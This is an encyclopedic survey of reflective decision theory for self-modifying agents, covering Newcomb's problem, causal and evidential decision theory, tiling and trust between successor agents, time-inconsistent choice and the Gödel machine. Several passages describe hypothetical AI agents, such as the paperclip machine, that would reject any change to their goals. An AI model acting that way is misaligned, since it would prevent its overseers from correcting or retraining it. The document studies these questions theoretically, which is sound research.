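# Reflective decision theory for self-modifying agents

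## What reflective decision theory is meant to achieve

Reflective decision theory is the search for a decision rule that an agent would keep if it could inspect and rewrite itself. Its competing rules and its puzzles come from philosophy, and its main impossibility result comes from mathematical logic. Most people who have worked on it were thinking about artificial agents, because a program can edit itself far more thoroughly than a person can.

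A program that chooses among actions may be able to edit the code that will make its next choice. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) points out that any agent with versatile enough means of acting on the environment that contains it can in principle do this, and examines whether it would. Stephen Omohundro had argued in 2008 that such an agent would at least keep its goals, since future versions that share a goal are more likely to reach it. But an agent could keep its goals and still conclude that they would be better served by a different decision rule, the procedure that turns beliefs and preferences into a choice. The agent has to use its current rule to decide whether to replace that rule, and this is the sense in which the decision theory is reflective.

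### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Nearly all of this work starts from expected utility. A utility function U assigns a number to every possible outcome, higher for outcomes the agent prefers, and a probability function P represents the agent's beliefs. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by how probable it would be if the agent did the act. The agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

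The phrase "would be if the agent did the act" is hard to make precise. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) illustrate this in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that produced much of the literature on self-modifying agents. Their example is a deterministic program in a deterministic environment. The program will take exactly one act, so evaluating any other act requires describing a world in which the program does something it does not in fact do, and there is more than one way to describe that world.

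Evidential decision theory (EDT) does it by conditioning. The value of an act a is

V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · U(o)

where o runs over the outcomes and P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o given that the agent does a. The best act is the one that the agent would be happiest to learn it had chosen. Causal decision theory (CDT) intervenes instead:

W(a) = Σₒ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

The expression do(a) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To evaluate it, one removes every arrow leading into the agent's act, sets the act to a, and follows the change along the remaining arrows. The act's causes keep their original probabilities. The two formulas give the same answer if the act correlates only with its own effects.

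Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both run into trouble with an agent that can study itself. If an agent has read its own code closely enough to be certain of its next act, it gives every alternative probability zero. Probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero are undefined, so EDT cannot rank the alternatives. CDT needs the act to appear as a single node in a causal graph, but there is no obvious node for an agent that is spread over several machines or whose processor overheats when it thinks too hard. Soares and Fallenstein raise both points, and they regard the lack of a theory of what "would happen" as the central gap in the field.

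The formulas disagree when something in the world correlates with the act without being an effect of it. The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published the first analysis of it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99% of the time put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would leave A behind. She has already left, and the agent may now take B alone or both boxes.

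Under EDT, taking only B counts as strong evidence that it contains the $1,000,000, so the expected value of that choice is 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The expected value of taking both boxes is 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only B, and with these payoffs it would do so for any predictor that is more than 50.05% accurate.

CDT treats the contents of box B as settled. Let p be the agent's probability that the million is there. Box B alone is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and both boxes are worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so the agent takes both. The predictor knows the agent reasons this way, so she typically leaves box B empty and the agent gets $1,000.

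Philosophers remain split, with 39.0% favouring two boxes and 31.2% favouring one in the 2020 PhilPapers survey. The usual defence of taking both, which Yudkowsky and Soares attribute to the philosopher James Joyce, is that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that an agent should not be faulted for being in a situation where rational dispositions are punished.

Reflective decision theory approaches the dispute over Newcomb's problem by asking whether an agent would edit its own code if it had the chance before the prediction was made. A CDT agent would, because an edit made that early helps cause the million to be in the box, so CDT recommends replacing itself. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) hold that a decision theory that recommends switching to another is "in some sense inconsistent", though they add that requiring a theory not to do this is a rather strict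 condition of rationality.

### Three kinds of consistency

The word "consistent" does several jobs in this literature, and the differences matter for what a theorem proves.

An agent is dynamically consistent if it later carries out the plan it earlier judged best. Demski and colleagues use threats to illustrate how an agent can fail to do this. An agent that signs a contract wants its partner to expect retaliation for any breach, because a partner who expects it will keep the contract. Once the partner has broken the contract, retaliating leaves the agent worse off and repairs nothing, so it is the wrong choice under both CDT and EDT. A partner who can work this out will not believe the threat. Mutually assured destruction has the same structure.

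A decision rule is reflectively consistent if an agent that follows it can approve an agent that follows the same rule. For example, an expected-utility satisficer either does nothing or takes some action whose expected utility exceeds a fixed threshold. It can accept an offer to become another satisficer with the same threshold, because its successor will also act only on plans that exceed the threshold. Satisficing is therefore reflectively consistent, but this does not guarantee that a satisficer will remain one. It may equally well approve becoming a maximiser, an agent that always looks for the highest expected utility, if the expected utility of switching exceeds the threshold.

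A property is reflectively stable if agents that have it approve only replacements that also have it. The standard example is a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It will ordinarily reject any change to that goal, because a successor with a different goal would make fewer paperclips. This goal is therefore reflectively stable, whereas satisficing is only reflectively consistent.

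An agent that foresees it will fail to carry out a threat has a reason to fix its later choice in advance, for instance by rewriting the code that will make it. Dynamic inconsistency is therefore one way a decision rule can come to recommend its own replacement.

Recent papers mostly use the term tiling, by analogy with a pattern that repeats across a plane. Demski and colleagues define it in terms of trust. They consider an agent making one decision and an agent making another, which may be the same agent later or a different one. The first agent trusts the second if it would not prefer to modify it, given the opportunity. A set of properties tiles if agents at earlier decisions trust agents at later ones, even when the available modifications include some that would remove the properties. Trust is relative to a list of possible modifications, so an agent might trust its later self when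 it can make only small patches but not when it can rewrite everything. Demski and colleagues also doubt that a desirable property will generally tile by itself, because the argument that it persists will depend on other features of the agent, which must also persist.

### How the name came into use

"Reflective decision theory" has never had one settled meaning. An early version of the entry *Reflective Decision Theory* on the wiki of LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, defined it as a theory that does not cause an agent to regret having used it. The entry's example of such regret was a causal decision theorist who misses out on the million dollars in Newcomb's problem. Editors later changed the definition to a theory that lets an agent act in a way that triggers no regret.

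Regret here has a narrow meaning. *Reflective Inconsistency*, a neighbouring entry by Academian and Swimmer963, defines it as a disagreement between earlier and later selves about what the earlier self should have done given only what it knew at the time. In their example, a person pays 5 dollars on Tuesday for a chance to win 6 dollars on a fair coin. The bet returns 3 dollars on average, and on Wednesday the person thinks that Tuesday's self should have known better. This counts as regret even if the coin landed heads and the person won, but a complaint based only on the coin landing tails does not, because nobody could have known that on Tuesday.

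This definition gives an awkward result in Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist who walks away with $1,000 does not think afterwards that taking both boxes was a mistake, because it still believes that, given what it knew, leaving box A would have cost it $1,000. It wishes it had been a different sort of agent when the predictor made her prediction. Its regret is about the rule rather than the act, so the earlier wording, about regretting having *used* a theory, fits the case better than the later wording about actions. The earlier wording also leads directly to self-modification, since an agent that can edit its code can change what sort of agent it is.

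The wider sense of the term builds on this idea. Edge's contributor profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes a reflective decision theory as a foundation for agents that repeatedly rewrite their own source code while keeping stable preferences. Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, elsewhere put such a theory at the top of his theoretical to-do list and said that it should be able to describe modifying the part of itself that does the modifying. On this reading, freedom from regret is a sign of success, but the theory itself must supply a criterion by which an agent judges proposed changes to itself.

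In 2013, nobody had a reflective decision theory in that sense. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013) showed how certain agents that reason by logical proof could approve building agents highly similar to themselves, including in their goals. They offered only a very crude extension to agents that reason with probabilities, and they listed finding a fundamental decision criterion for self-modifying probabilistic agents as an open problem.

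### The choice problem and the trust problem

Work on reflective decision theory asks which decision rule an agent would choose if it used that same rule to make the choice, and how a reasoner can trust a successor whose thoughts it cannot foresee. MIRI's research agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, covers the first question under "Decision Theory" and the second under "Vingean Reflection". The latter is named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who remarked on how hard it is to write a character cleverer than its author.

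The choice problem may have too many answers. *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (Yudkowsky, 2016) first illustrates this with goals. Gandhi would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he can foresee what he would do after taking it. The paperclip machine would refuse a pill that would make it care about people, for the same kind of reason. Each approves of itself, so we cannot use self-approval to decide which of them to build. Yudkowsky thinks much the same is true of decision rules. A CDT agent would replace itself with a design he calls "son of CDT", and an agent with that design appears to endorse its own decision rule. So does an agent that follows updateless decision theory, which means judging choices by the beliefs it started with, before its latest observations, though the two endorse their rules in different ways. A self-improving machine will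 eventually correct a mistaken belief about gravity, but on his account it has no reason to correct a decision rule that it already endorses.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed in a comment that such settings will not correct themselves, but suggested that designers could build a system that defers to what people would conclude about decision theory on reflection, and treat its first rule as provisional. He argued that getting the system to defer to human values requires the same techniques anyway. He was also not convinced that an imperfect interim rule would lead to disaster. If he is right, the choice problem is still worth solving, but solving it early is less important.

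The trust problem would remain even if everyone agreed on the rule. An agent usually wants a successor that reasons better than it does, and it would have little to gain from building one if it could already work out everything the successor would think. Similarly, people expect a strong chess program to win but can't predict its moves. The Vingean principle therefore requires that a theory allow an agent to trust a successor without predicting its exact actions. The agent has to reason about what the successor is like. The most direct way is to prove that whatever the successor proves is true, but this runs into the Löbian obstacle, a limit on what a consistent formal system can prove about its own proofs.

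Yudkowsky and Herreshoff turned to mathematical proof because the risk of error accumulates over repeated rewrites. If every rewrite carries an independent 1% risk of catastrophic failure, the chance that at least one of a hundred rewrites fails is about 63%. Testing a new version on sample problems leaves some such risk each time. A proof is only as reliable as its axioms, but if the axioms are true, relying on the hundredth proof is no riskier than relying on the first. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff applied this argument to changes inside the orderly environment of a computer chip, but did not extend it to everything an agent might do in the world.

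### Four tests for a proposal

The two problems together suggest four tests. The tests collect demands that recur in the literature, but they are not an official checklist.

A proposal should be judged only on fair problems, meaning problems whose payoffs depend on what the agent does or would do and not on how it reaches its decisions. Without that restriction, no rule could pass. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a rule that always picks the alphabetically first option, and a predictor who rewards only agents that follow it. Any other agent would do better by switching to that rule, but this doesn't show that the rule is a good one. Demski and colleagues think it fair to penalise an agent for walking east but unfair to penalise it for being written in C++ rather than Python. The most important disagreement about fairness concerns Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares count it as fair because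 an agent only has to be predictably willing to take one box to get the million. Someone who thinks the predictor rewards irrationality will disagree, and so won't be impressed by a rule that passes this test.

An agent using a proposed theory should also be able to approve a more capable successor, and it should reject bad changes. It could easily meet the first requirement alone by accepting every change, or the second alone by rejecting every change, but meeting both has proved hard. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, found that agents reasoning within ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot justify even obviously correct modifications to themselves. Assuming stronger self-trust removes this obstacle but allows "blatantly terrible decisions". In one family of cases, the agent postpones a task at every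 step because it trusts its later self to do it, so the task never gets done.

Finally, a proposal should run on finite computation. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found none of the available criteria for a bounded agent satisfactory. Maximising expected utility over all possible programs is impossible in practice. Satisficing is too weak, since a satisficer will accept any successor that meets its threshold. They judged the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's criterion for when a program should replace itself with another to be underspecified. They nevertheless chose to begin with agents that have unlimited computing power, and they defended the choice by analogy with chess. An algorithm for perfect play on an infinitely fast computer is far from Deep Blue, but someone who could not write even that algorithm would be confused about what chess is. They admitted they were not certain that the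 same holds for self-modifying agents.

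## Why standard decision theories recommend their own replacement (1955 to 2012)

Economists and philosophers studied agents that want to restrict their own later choices long before anyone studied programs that rewrite themselves. The early work concerned people who cannot stick to a plan because their priorities change over time. Later work concerned agents whose goals stay fixed but who would still do better with a different decision rule.

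### Plans that a later self abandons

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagined a consumer who has a fixed stock to use up by a final date T and must decide how much to consume at each moment. Nothing is uncertain. At date τ the consumer ranks the possible plans by

Φ(τ) = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt

with the integral running from 0 to T. Here C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the satisfaction it brings on that date, and λ is a weight that depends on how far t lies from the present. If champagne matters more on a birthday, that belongs in u, and it stays the same as the birthday approaches. The weight λ changes for every date as that date comes closer.

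Suppose a consumer gives today a weight of 1, tomorrow 0.6 and the day after 0.5. On Monday the consumer gives Tuesday 1.2 times the weight of Wednesday. By Tuesday the ratio has risen to about 1.7, so the consumer spends some of what Monday's plan had set aside for Wednesday, despite having learned nothing new. Strotz showed that a consumer is sure to avoid this only if the weights follow λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k. The discount rate is then the same for every future date, so the relative weight of any two dates never changes.

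Strotz called a consumer who fails to notice the conflict a spendthrift. A consumer who does notice it has two strategies. Precommitment means removing the later options or attaching a penalty to them. Strotz did this himself by taking his annual salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, even though he lost interest by doing so. Consistent planning means giving up the ideal plan for the best one that the consumer will actually carry out. Strotz thought people would always prefer precommitment if they were certain about the future, but that they use it sparingly because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities will come up.

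Later writers call ignoring the conflict naive or myopic choice, and planning around it sophisticated choice. The philosopher Edward McClennen, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), defended a third response, resolute choice. A resolute chooser carries out Monday's plan on Tuesday because she adopted it on Monday, even if nothing external holds her to it. *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* reports an experiment in which most subjects were naive or resolute and very few were sophisticated, though this doesn't show which response is rational.

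In Strotz's conflict, Monday's self and Tuesday's self each maximise correctly but maximise different things, so the decision rule is not at fault. Strotz likened a person over time to a crowd of separate individuals. An agent with constant discounting avoids this conflict but may still want to replace its decision rule.

### Methods that recommend themselves

The philosopher David Lewis studied self-recommendation in rules for forming beliefs. An inductive method uses evidence to estimate what one hasn't observed, and it can also estimate the accuracy of inductive methods, including itself. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimate, no rival is more accurate. He compared choosing a method to choosing among consumer magazines that rank consumer magazines, since a reader who relies on one of the rankings has already picked a magazine.

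Lewis argued that adopting a modest method would be unreasonable. His later reply, *Spielman and Lewis on Inductive Immodesty*, explained that anyone who trusts such a method should start by taking its advice to switch to a rival. Lewis also tested a family of methods devised by Rudolf Carnap, which differ in how quickly observed frequencies override the method's initial expectations. Under one measure of accuracy, exactly one method in the family is immodest. Unfortunately, it is sometimes the "straight rule", which sets the probability of an outcome equal to its observed frequency. After three tosses that all landed heads, the straight rule assigns probability 1 to heads on the next toss.

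Lewis concluded that the assumptions behind the result should be re-examined, starting with the measure of accuracy, not that anyone should adopt the straight rule. For Lewis, then, a method that recommends itself has met a condition of stable trust but may still be a bad method. We can also test whether a decision rule recommends itself, since choosing a decision rule is itself a decision. Causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test in Newcomb's problem.

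### A causal decision theorist edits its code

Suppose a CDT agent learns on Monday that the predictor, who is right 99% of the time, will study its code on Tuesday, and that it will face the two boxes on Wednesday. The agent can expect $990,000 if it rewrites itself to take only the opaque box, and $11,000 if it leaves its code alone and takes both. Evidential decision theory (EDT) assigns the same values to taking one box and taking both. CDT can accept them here because Monday's rewrite causally affects the code the predictor reads on Tuesday, which in turn affects what she puts in the opaque box. CDT therefore approves the rewrite, and the agent would pay up to $979,000 for it.

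Now suppose the predictor studied the code on Sunday and has already filled the boxes. The rewrite can no longer affect what they contain, and a successor that takes only the opaque box would forgo $1,000, so a CDT agent would reject the rewrite.

An agent that expects to meet many predictors would combine the two answers by designing a successor on Monday that takes one box if the prediction depends causally on Monday's rewrite, and both boxes if it doesn't. The date of the prediction is only a rough guide to whether it does. A predictor might copy the agent's code on Sunday and wait until Tuesday to work out her prediction from the copy. Nothing the agent does on Monday can alter that copy, so the successor will take both boxes even though the prediction comes after the rewrite. She may be as accurate as the predictor who reads the new code, because the old code already determines how the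 agent will rewrite itself on Monday. If so, she leaves the opaque box empty and the successor gets $1,000.

Yudkowsky calls this successor "son of CDT". It doesn't follow CDT, since it sometimes leaves $1,000 behind when the boxes are already full, and it doesn't follow EDT either, since it treats two equally accurate predictors differently depending on when they obtained their information. Someone who finds CDT's original reasoning compelling will see nothing wrong with this, but to anyone else the cutoff looks arbitrary, because it depends on when the agent got access to its own code.

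### Parfit's hitchhiker

An EDT agent takes one box in the standard Newcomb's problem, so it has no reason to rewrite itself there. It does have a reason in a case that the philosopher Derek Parfit devised. A traveller without cash is dying of thirst in the desert. A driver offers to take the traveller to town for $1,000, payable on arrival. The driver is selfish and a good judge of character, and will make the trip only if he predicts that the traveller will pay.

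Suppose survival is worth $1,000,000 to the traveller and the driver is right 99% of the time. A traveller who will pay on arrival can expect 0.99 × $999,000, or $989,010, while one who won't pay can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000, or $10,000.

Once in town, the traveller knows that it is safe. An EDT agent therefore assigns probability 1 to being safe whether or not it pays. Paying costs $1,000 and is no longer evidence of anything good, so the agent keeps the money. The driver can foresee this and leaves the agent in the desert. A CDT agent also refuses to pay, because paying does not cause a rescue that has already happened, and so it is left in the desert too. While still in the desert, either agent would choose to sign an enforceable contract to pay, or to rewrite itself into an agent that pays.

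However, the two agents want to bind themselves for different reasons. In the desert, the EDT agent prefers paying on arrival to not paying, because paying is correlated with being rescued. Once in town, it prefers not to pay. The CDT agent always regards the payment as a loss of $1,000, but in the desert it wants to be the kind of agent that pays, because being that kind of agent would cause the driver to take it to town.

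Reversals like the EDT agent's are the subject of a principle that Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets, or: Edith Piaf Revamps Decision Theory*, calls Desire Reflection. It requires that how desirable something is to an agent now should equal the agent's present expectation of how desirable it will be later:

Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

Arntzenius relies on a weaker version, which forbids only violations that come from learning new evidence. To defend it, he imagines a friend who shares your initial beliefs and your utilities and then learns more. If the friend is not allowed to pass on the information but can advise you, you should take the advice. Your better-informed future self is in the same position as the friend, so you should not now want something you expect her to advise against.

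Arntzenius uses a small Newcomb's problem to show that EDT violates the weak version. One box contains $1, the other contains either $10 or nothing, and the predictor is right 90% of the time. For an EDT agent called Mary, taking only the uncertain box is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. She types her choice into a computer and then sees what the boxes contain before anyone acts on her instruction. Taking both would give her $1 instead of nothing if the uncertain box is empty, and $11 instead of $10 if it is full. Mary knows before she types that she will wish for both boxes whatever she sees.

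Reversals like this occur because EDT uses probabilities conditional on an act. An agent's expectation of its own future probability for an event should equal its present probability, but the same doesn't hold for these conditional probabilities. CDT averages over hypotheses about how outcomes depend on acts, weighted by their unconditional probabilities. Arntzenius proves that CDT satisfies the weak principle for any information available before the act, as long as the hypotheses are detailed enough.

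CDT thus satisfies the weak principle and still recommends its own replacement. The principle compares an agent's attitudes to an act before and after the agent learns something. A CDT agent in Newcomb's problem never changes its attitude to taking both boxes, so it does not violate the principle. It would still like to change its disposition, because other people respond to that.

### Dispositions and acts

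Many defenders of the standard theories accept all this arithmetic but deny that it counts against them. They hold that an agent can have good reason to acquire a disposition without having good reason to perform the acts it later produces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) retells Parfit's example of a robber who threatens to shoot a man's children unless the man, Moe, opens his safe. Moe expects the robber to kill the whole family even if he obeys, so as to leave no witnesses. He takes a drug that makes him briefly irrational and starts urging the robber to kill the children, giving his love for them as the reason. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police arrive. Taking the drug was rational, but what Moe says under its influence is not. Similarly, a CDT agent might act rationally when it rewrites itself on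 Monday, even though its successor acts irrationally when it leaves $1,000 behind on Wednesday.

Critics of CDT ask why its followers are not rich if the theory is so smart. Lewis used the question as the title of a paper, "Why Ain'cha Rich?". In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Wolfgang Spohn reports the familiar basic answer that the predictor rewards irrationality. He had accepted this answer since 1976 but came to find it self-pitying, and he now thinks that "this must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality".

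Arntzenius instead describes a case in which EDT agents predictably end up poor. Mary, an EDT agent, must bet on each of a series of baseball games, and she knows that the Yankees beat the Red Sox 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. She bets on the Red Sox whatever he says, because she would rather lose $1 than $2 and would rather win $2 than $1. She loses an average of 70 cents a game. A CDT agent who weighs the bets by how likely each team is to win ignores the predictions, bets on the Yankees and gains an average of 70 cents a game.

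The baseball case is a good reply to someone who says that EDT agents always end up richer. It is less useful to the CDT agent deciding on Monday whether to edit its code, because that agent is comparing two versions of itself by its own standard, not itself with followers of EDT, and its current version loses by $979,000. The story of Moe doesn't give the agent a reason to keep its rule either. If acquiring the new disposition is rational, then a rational agent that can edit itself will not remain a CDT agent, whether or not we call its successor's acts rational. The distinction between dispositions and acts may save CDT as an account of which acts are rational, but not as a rule that an agent would keep.

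David Gauthier and McClennen reject the distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they hold that being rational means following the deliberative procedure that best serves one's concerns, which is not always the procedure of picking the best act at each moment. They apply this to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars tomorrow morning if at midnight tonight you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you ill for a day but do no lasting harm. By the time you are due to drink it, the money will either be in your account or not, so you will have no reason to drink. You can see this in advance, so it is hard to form the intention. Someone who reliably carries out plans that were worth adopting can form it and collect the million. Gauthier and McClennen regard drinking the toxin as what rationality then requires, rather than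 as a regrettable side effect of a useful disposition, and their agent would also pay the driver.

Many philosophers find it absurd that drinking the toxin could be rational, and they count this against the view. Michael Bratman also used to argue that a rational agent should sometimes stick to a plan against its current preferences, but in work from 2014 and 2018 he suggests that there is instead rational pressure to change the preferences. This would make a resolute agent easier to understand, since it would no longer act against what it wants. But it would also make resoluteness a modest kind of self-modification, which again raises the question of whether the agent had reason to undergo it.

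Another defence of the standard theories attributes some bad outcomes to the agent's inability to bind itself. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne discussed cases in which an agent must make infinitely many decisions. In one, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many slices, and she will be expelled from Eden if she eats infinitely many of them. Each slice is worth eating whatever she does about the others, so she eats them all. They argued that such cases don't count against a decision rule if they are disastrous only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, shows that this claim has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory, and he suggests rejecting it. Applied to Newcomb's problem, the claim would remove the objection that CDT's followers end up poor, because a CDT agent that can bind itself early enough gets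 the million and only agents without that ability do badly.

In 2022, Wolfgang Schwarz was more sympathetic to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne's own conclusion that ideally rational agents need a capacity to bind themselves. Meacham had compared this to saying that such agents need a capacity to randomise, a claim he considered clearly false. Schwarz accepts that claim too. For an agent that can rewrite its code, the capacity to bind itself is a matter of engineering, so the remaining question is which commitments it should make. Schmied, in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes taking this question out of decision theory and treating it as something like cooperation with one's past self.

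### Repairs from within

Several philosophers have tried to make the standard theories more stable without giving up their basic formulas. Richard Jeffrey, whose version of EDT became the standard one, proposed that an agent should choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best on the supposition that the agent has finally decided on it. Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, gives a causal version of the definition. Writing δA for the decision to do A, the act A is ratifiable if

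U(A | δA) ≥ U(B | δA) for every alternative B

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take one box is 99% sure that the million is there. If only the decision, and not the final movement of the hand, is evidence about the prediction, taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000, so taking one box is not ratifiable. After a decision to take both boxes, one box is worth $10,000 and both are worth $11,000, so taking both is ratifiable. Jeffrey used ratifiability to bring EDT into line with CDT, though Spohn notes that Jeffrey changed his mind about the problem several times. For a self-modifying agent, the change is a step backwards. Plain EDT has no reason to rewrite itself before a standard Newcomb prediction, but EDT with a ratifiability requirement takes both boxes, so it has the same reason to rewrite itself as CDT does.

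Sometimes no act is ratifiable. Andy Egan produced several such cases as counterexamples to CDT, and Joyce works through one called Murder Lesion. You are aiming a gun at a despot. Killing him would be worth 10, missing him would be worth −30 because he would take revenge on the country, and not shooting is worth 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that strengthens their resolve but makes their hands shake. Among people with the lesion, 80% manage to shoot, and all who shoot miss. Among people without it, only 10% manage to shoot, and they never miss.

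At first your probability of having the lesion is 0.2, so shooting is worth 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, and CDT seems to recommend it. But two thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion, so if you decide to shoot, the value of shooting falls to about −17 and you regret the decision. If you decide not to shoot, you become fairly sure you don't have the lesion, the value of shooting rises to about 8, and you regret that decision too.

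Arntzenius regards this instability as a defect in CDT because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. Drawing on work by Brian Skyrms, he proposes that an agent should deliberate in small steps. It calculates the value of each act, becomes somewhat more confident that it will do the better one, updates its other beliefs and calculates again, until nothing changes. The result may be a set of probabilities over acts rather than a single act. Arntzenius tentatively holds that decision theory then evaluates these probabilities rather than the acts themselves, which he admits is odd.

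Joyce uses the same kind of process but thinks CDT required it all along. An agent should act on its current estimates only once they include all the relevant and freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. He compares an agent that shoots straight away to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the one she already has face down. In Murder Lesion, finding shooting attractive is evidence of the lesion, and the agent has to take this into account. Deliberation settles when the probability of the lesion reaches 0.25, where shooting is worth exactly 0. The agent may then shoot, hold its fire or toss a coin. It will regret whatever it decides, but Joyce doesn't think this makes the decision irrational.

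Deliberating in this way gives CDT a sensible answer to Egan's cases but doesn't change its choice in Newcomb's problem. As Joyce points out, taking both boxes comes out ahead by the same margin however confident the agent is about the prediction, so further deliberation can't change the result. The agent therefore still has reason to rewrite itself before the predictor examines it.

Spohn goes further and argues that CDT recommends taking only one box once we model the agent properly. He presented a first version of the argument in 2003. An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has one node for the act, one for the prediction and one for the payoff. Spohn adds a node for the agent's decision, by which he means the whole state of belief, desire and intention that produces the act. In his model, this state causes both the prediction and the act, which explains the predictor's success.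 An agent that asks which decision state would have the best effects will therefore compare $990,000 with $11,000 and decide to take one box. Every arrow in the graph represents ordinary causation, forward in time.

Spohn explains the difference with three stories about smoking. If smoking causes cancer, you shouldn't smoke. If a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, and smoking itself is harmless, you may as well smoke. But if the desire to smoke causes cancer directly, you have a reason not to have the desire, and so not to smoke. He thinks Newcomb's problem resembles the last story. The toxin puzzle resembles it too, since the reward depends on an intention that also causes the agent to drink. The agent has to resolve before midnight to drink the toxin, and must refuse to reconsider.

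The model works only if the agent's decision comes before the prediction, but in the usual version of the problem the agent doesn't start thinking until it stands in front of the boxes. Spohn replies that a rational agent may have been committed to one box all along and that deliberation only reveals this to it, much as most people believe that there are no polar bears in Africa without ever having thought about it. He concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. If the agent does make up its mind in front of the boxes, his own graphs imply that it should take both. Spohn's agent therefore takes one box under much the same condition as the successor that a CDT agent would build for itself, which is that something in the agent affects the prediction. Spohn's agent meets this condition more often, because it can be committed without first rewriting itself. But this assumes that people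 have such commitments, which is hard to check. A program could satisfy the assumption more simply by storing its decision and looking it up later.

### When the choices come one after another

Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, has argued that CDT also goes wrong when an agent chooses in sequence. Schwarz responded in 2021 in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. The dispute concerns a case called Newcomb Insurance. The transparent box is empty, and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing the opaque box's contents, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. The total payoffs are as follows.

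| Choice and bet | One box predicted | Two boxes predicted |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

The agent is almost certain that the predictor is right, so it will later bet "right". Knowing this, it can settle on one box and expect $125, or settle on two boxes and expect $25, and either decision will look correct once it has made it. But in both columns, taking two boxes and betting "wrong" beats taking one box and betting "right", and taking one box and betting "wrong" beats taking two boxes and betting "right". A CDT agent therefore knowingly follows a sequence of choices that leaves it worse off than another sequence would have. Ahmed concludes that causal decision theorists can no longer justify taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem by saying that taking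 one box would mean knowingly ending up worse off than they could have been.

Schwarz thinks they can. He argues that an agent should make the most of what it controls, and in the first stage it doesn't control its later bet. It should treat its future acts like another person's. Two prisoners who betray each other would both have done better by staying silent, but neither could have brought that about alone. Schwarz accepts that dynamic consistency can therefore fail under CDT, and he doesn't see this as a flaw.

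This defence depends on the agent's inability to control its later choices, which self-modification would change. If the agent could rewrite itself at the start and fix the choice and the bet together, it would have to compare whole rows of the table, and whichever row it settled on, some other row would then be better. Schwarz calculates that the only stable outcome in that case is a state of indecision worth $75. By his figures, an agent that chooses step by step, using the version of CDT he prefers, takes one box, bets "right" and expects $125, which is $50 more than it would expect if it could bind itself.

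## Programs that rewrite themselves when a calculation approves (2003 to 2021)

The agents in the previous section rewrite themselves because somebody else will respond to what they are like. A program may also rewrite itself simply because it has found a better program. It must then calculate whether to make the change, and its designers will want to know whether it will still pursue its original goal after many such changes.

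### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose self-referential formulas inspired the design.

The machine has a single life of T time steps. It may receive a reward r at each step, and its utility at any moment is the total reward it can expect from then on:

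u(s, Env) = E[r(now) + … + r(T) | s, Env]

Here s is the content of the machine's memory and Env is the state of its environment. The initial program has two parts. One interacts with the environment and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, even a poor one. The other is a proof searcher, which looks for proofs about the machine itself.

The searcher starts from axioms stored in the initial program. They describe how each instruction changes the memory, which events bring rewards or penalties, what the designer knows about the environment, what the memory contained at the start, and what the utility function is. They also include standard arithmetic and probability theory. The program therefore contains a complete description of itself. It can do so without circularity because a program can be written to print its own text.

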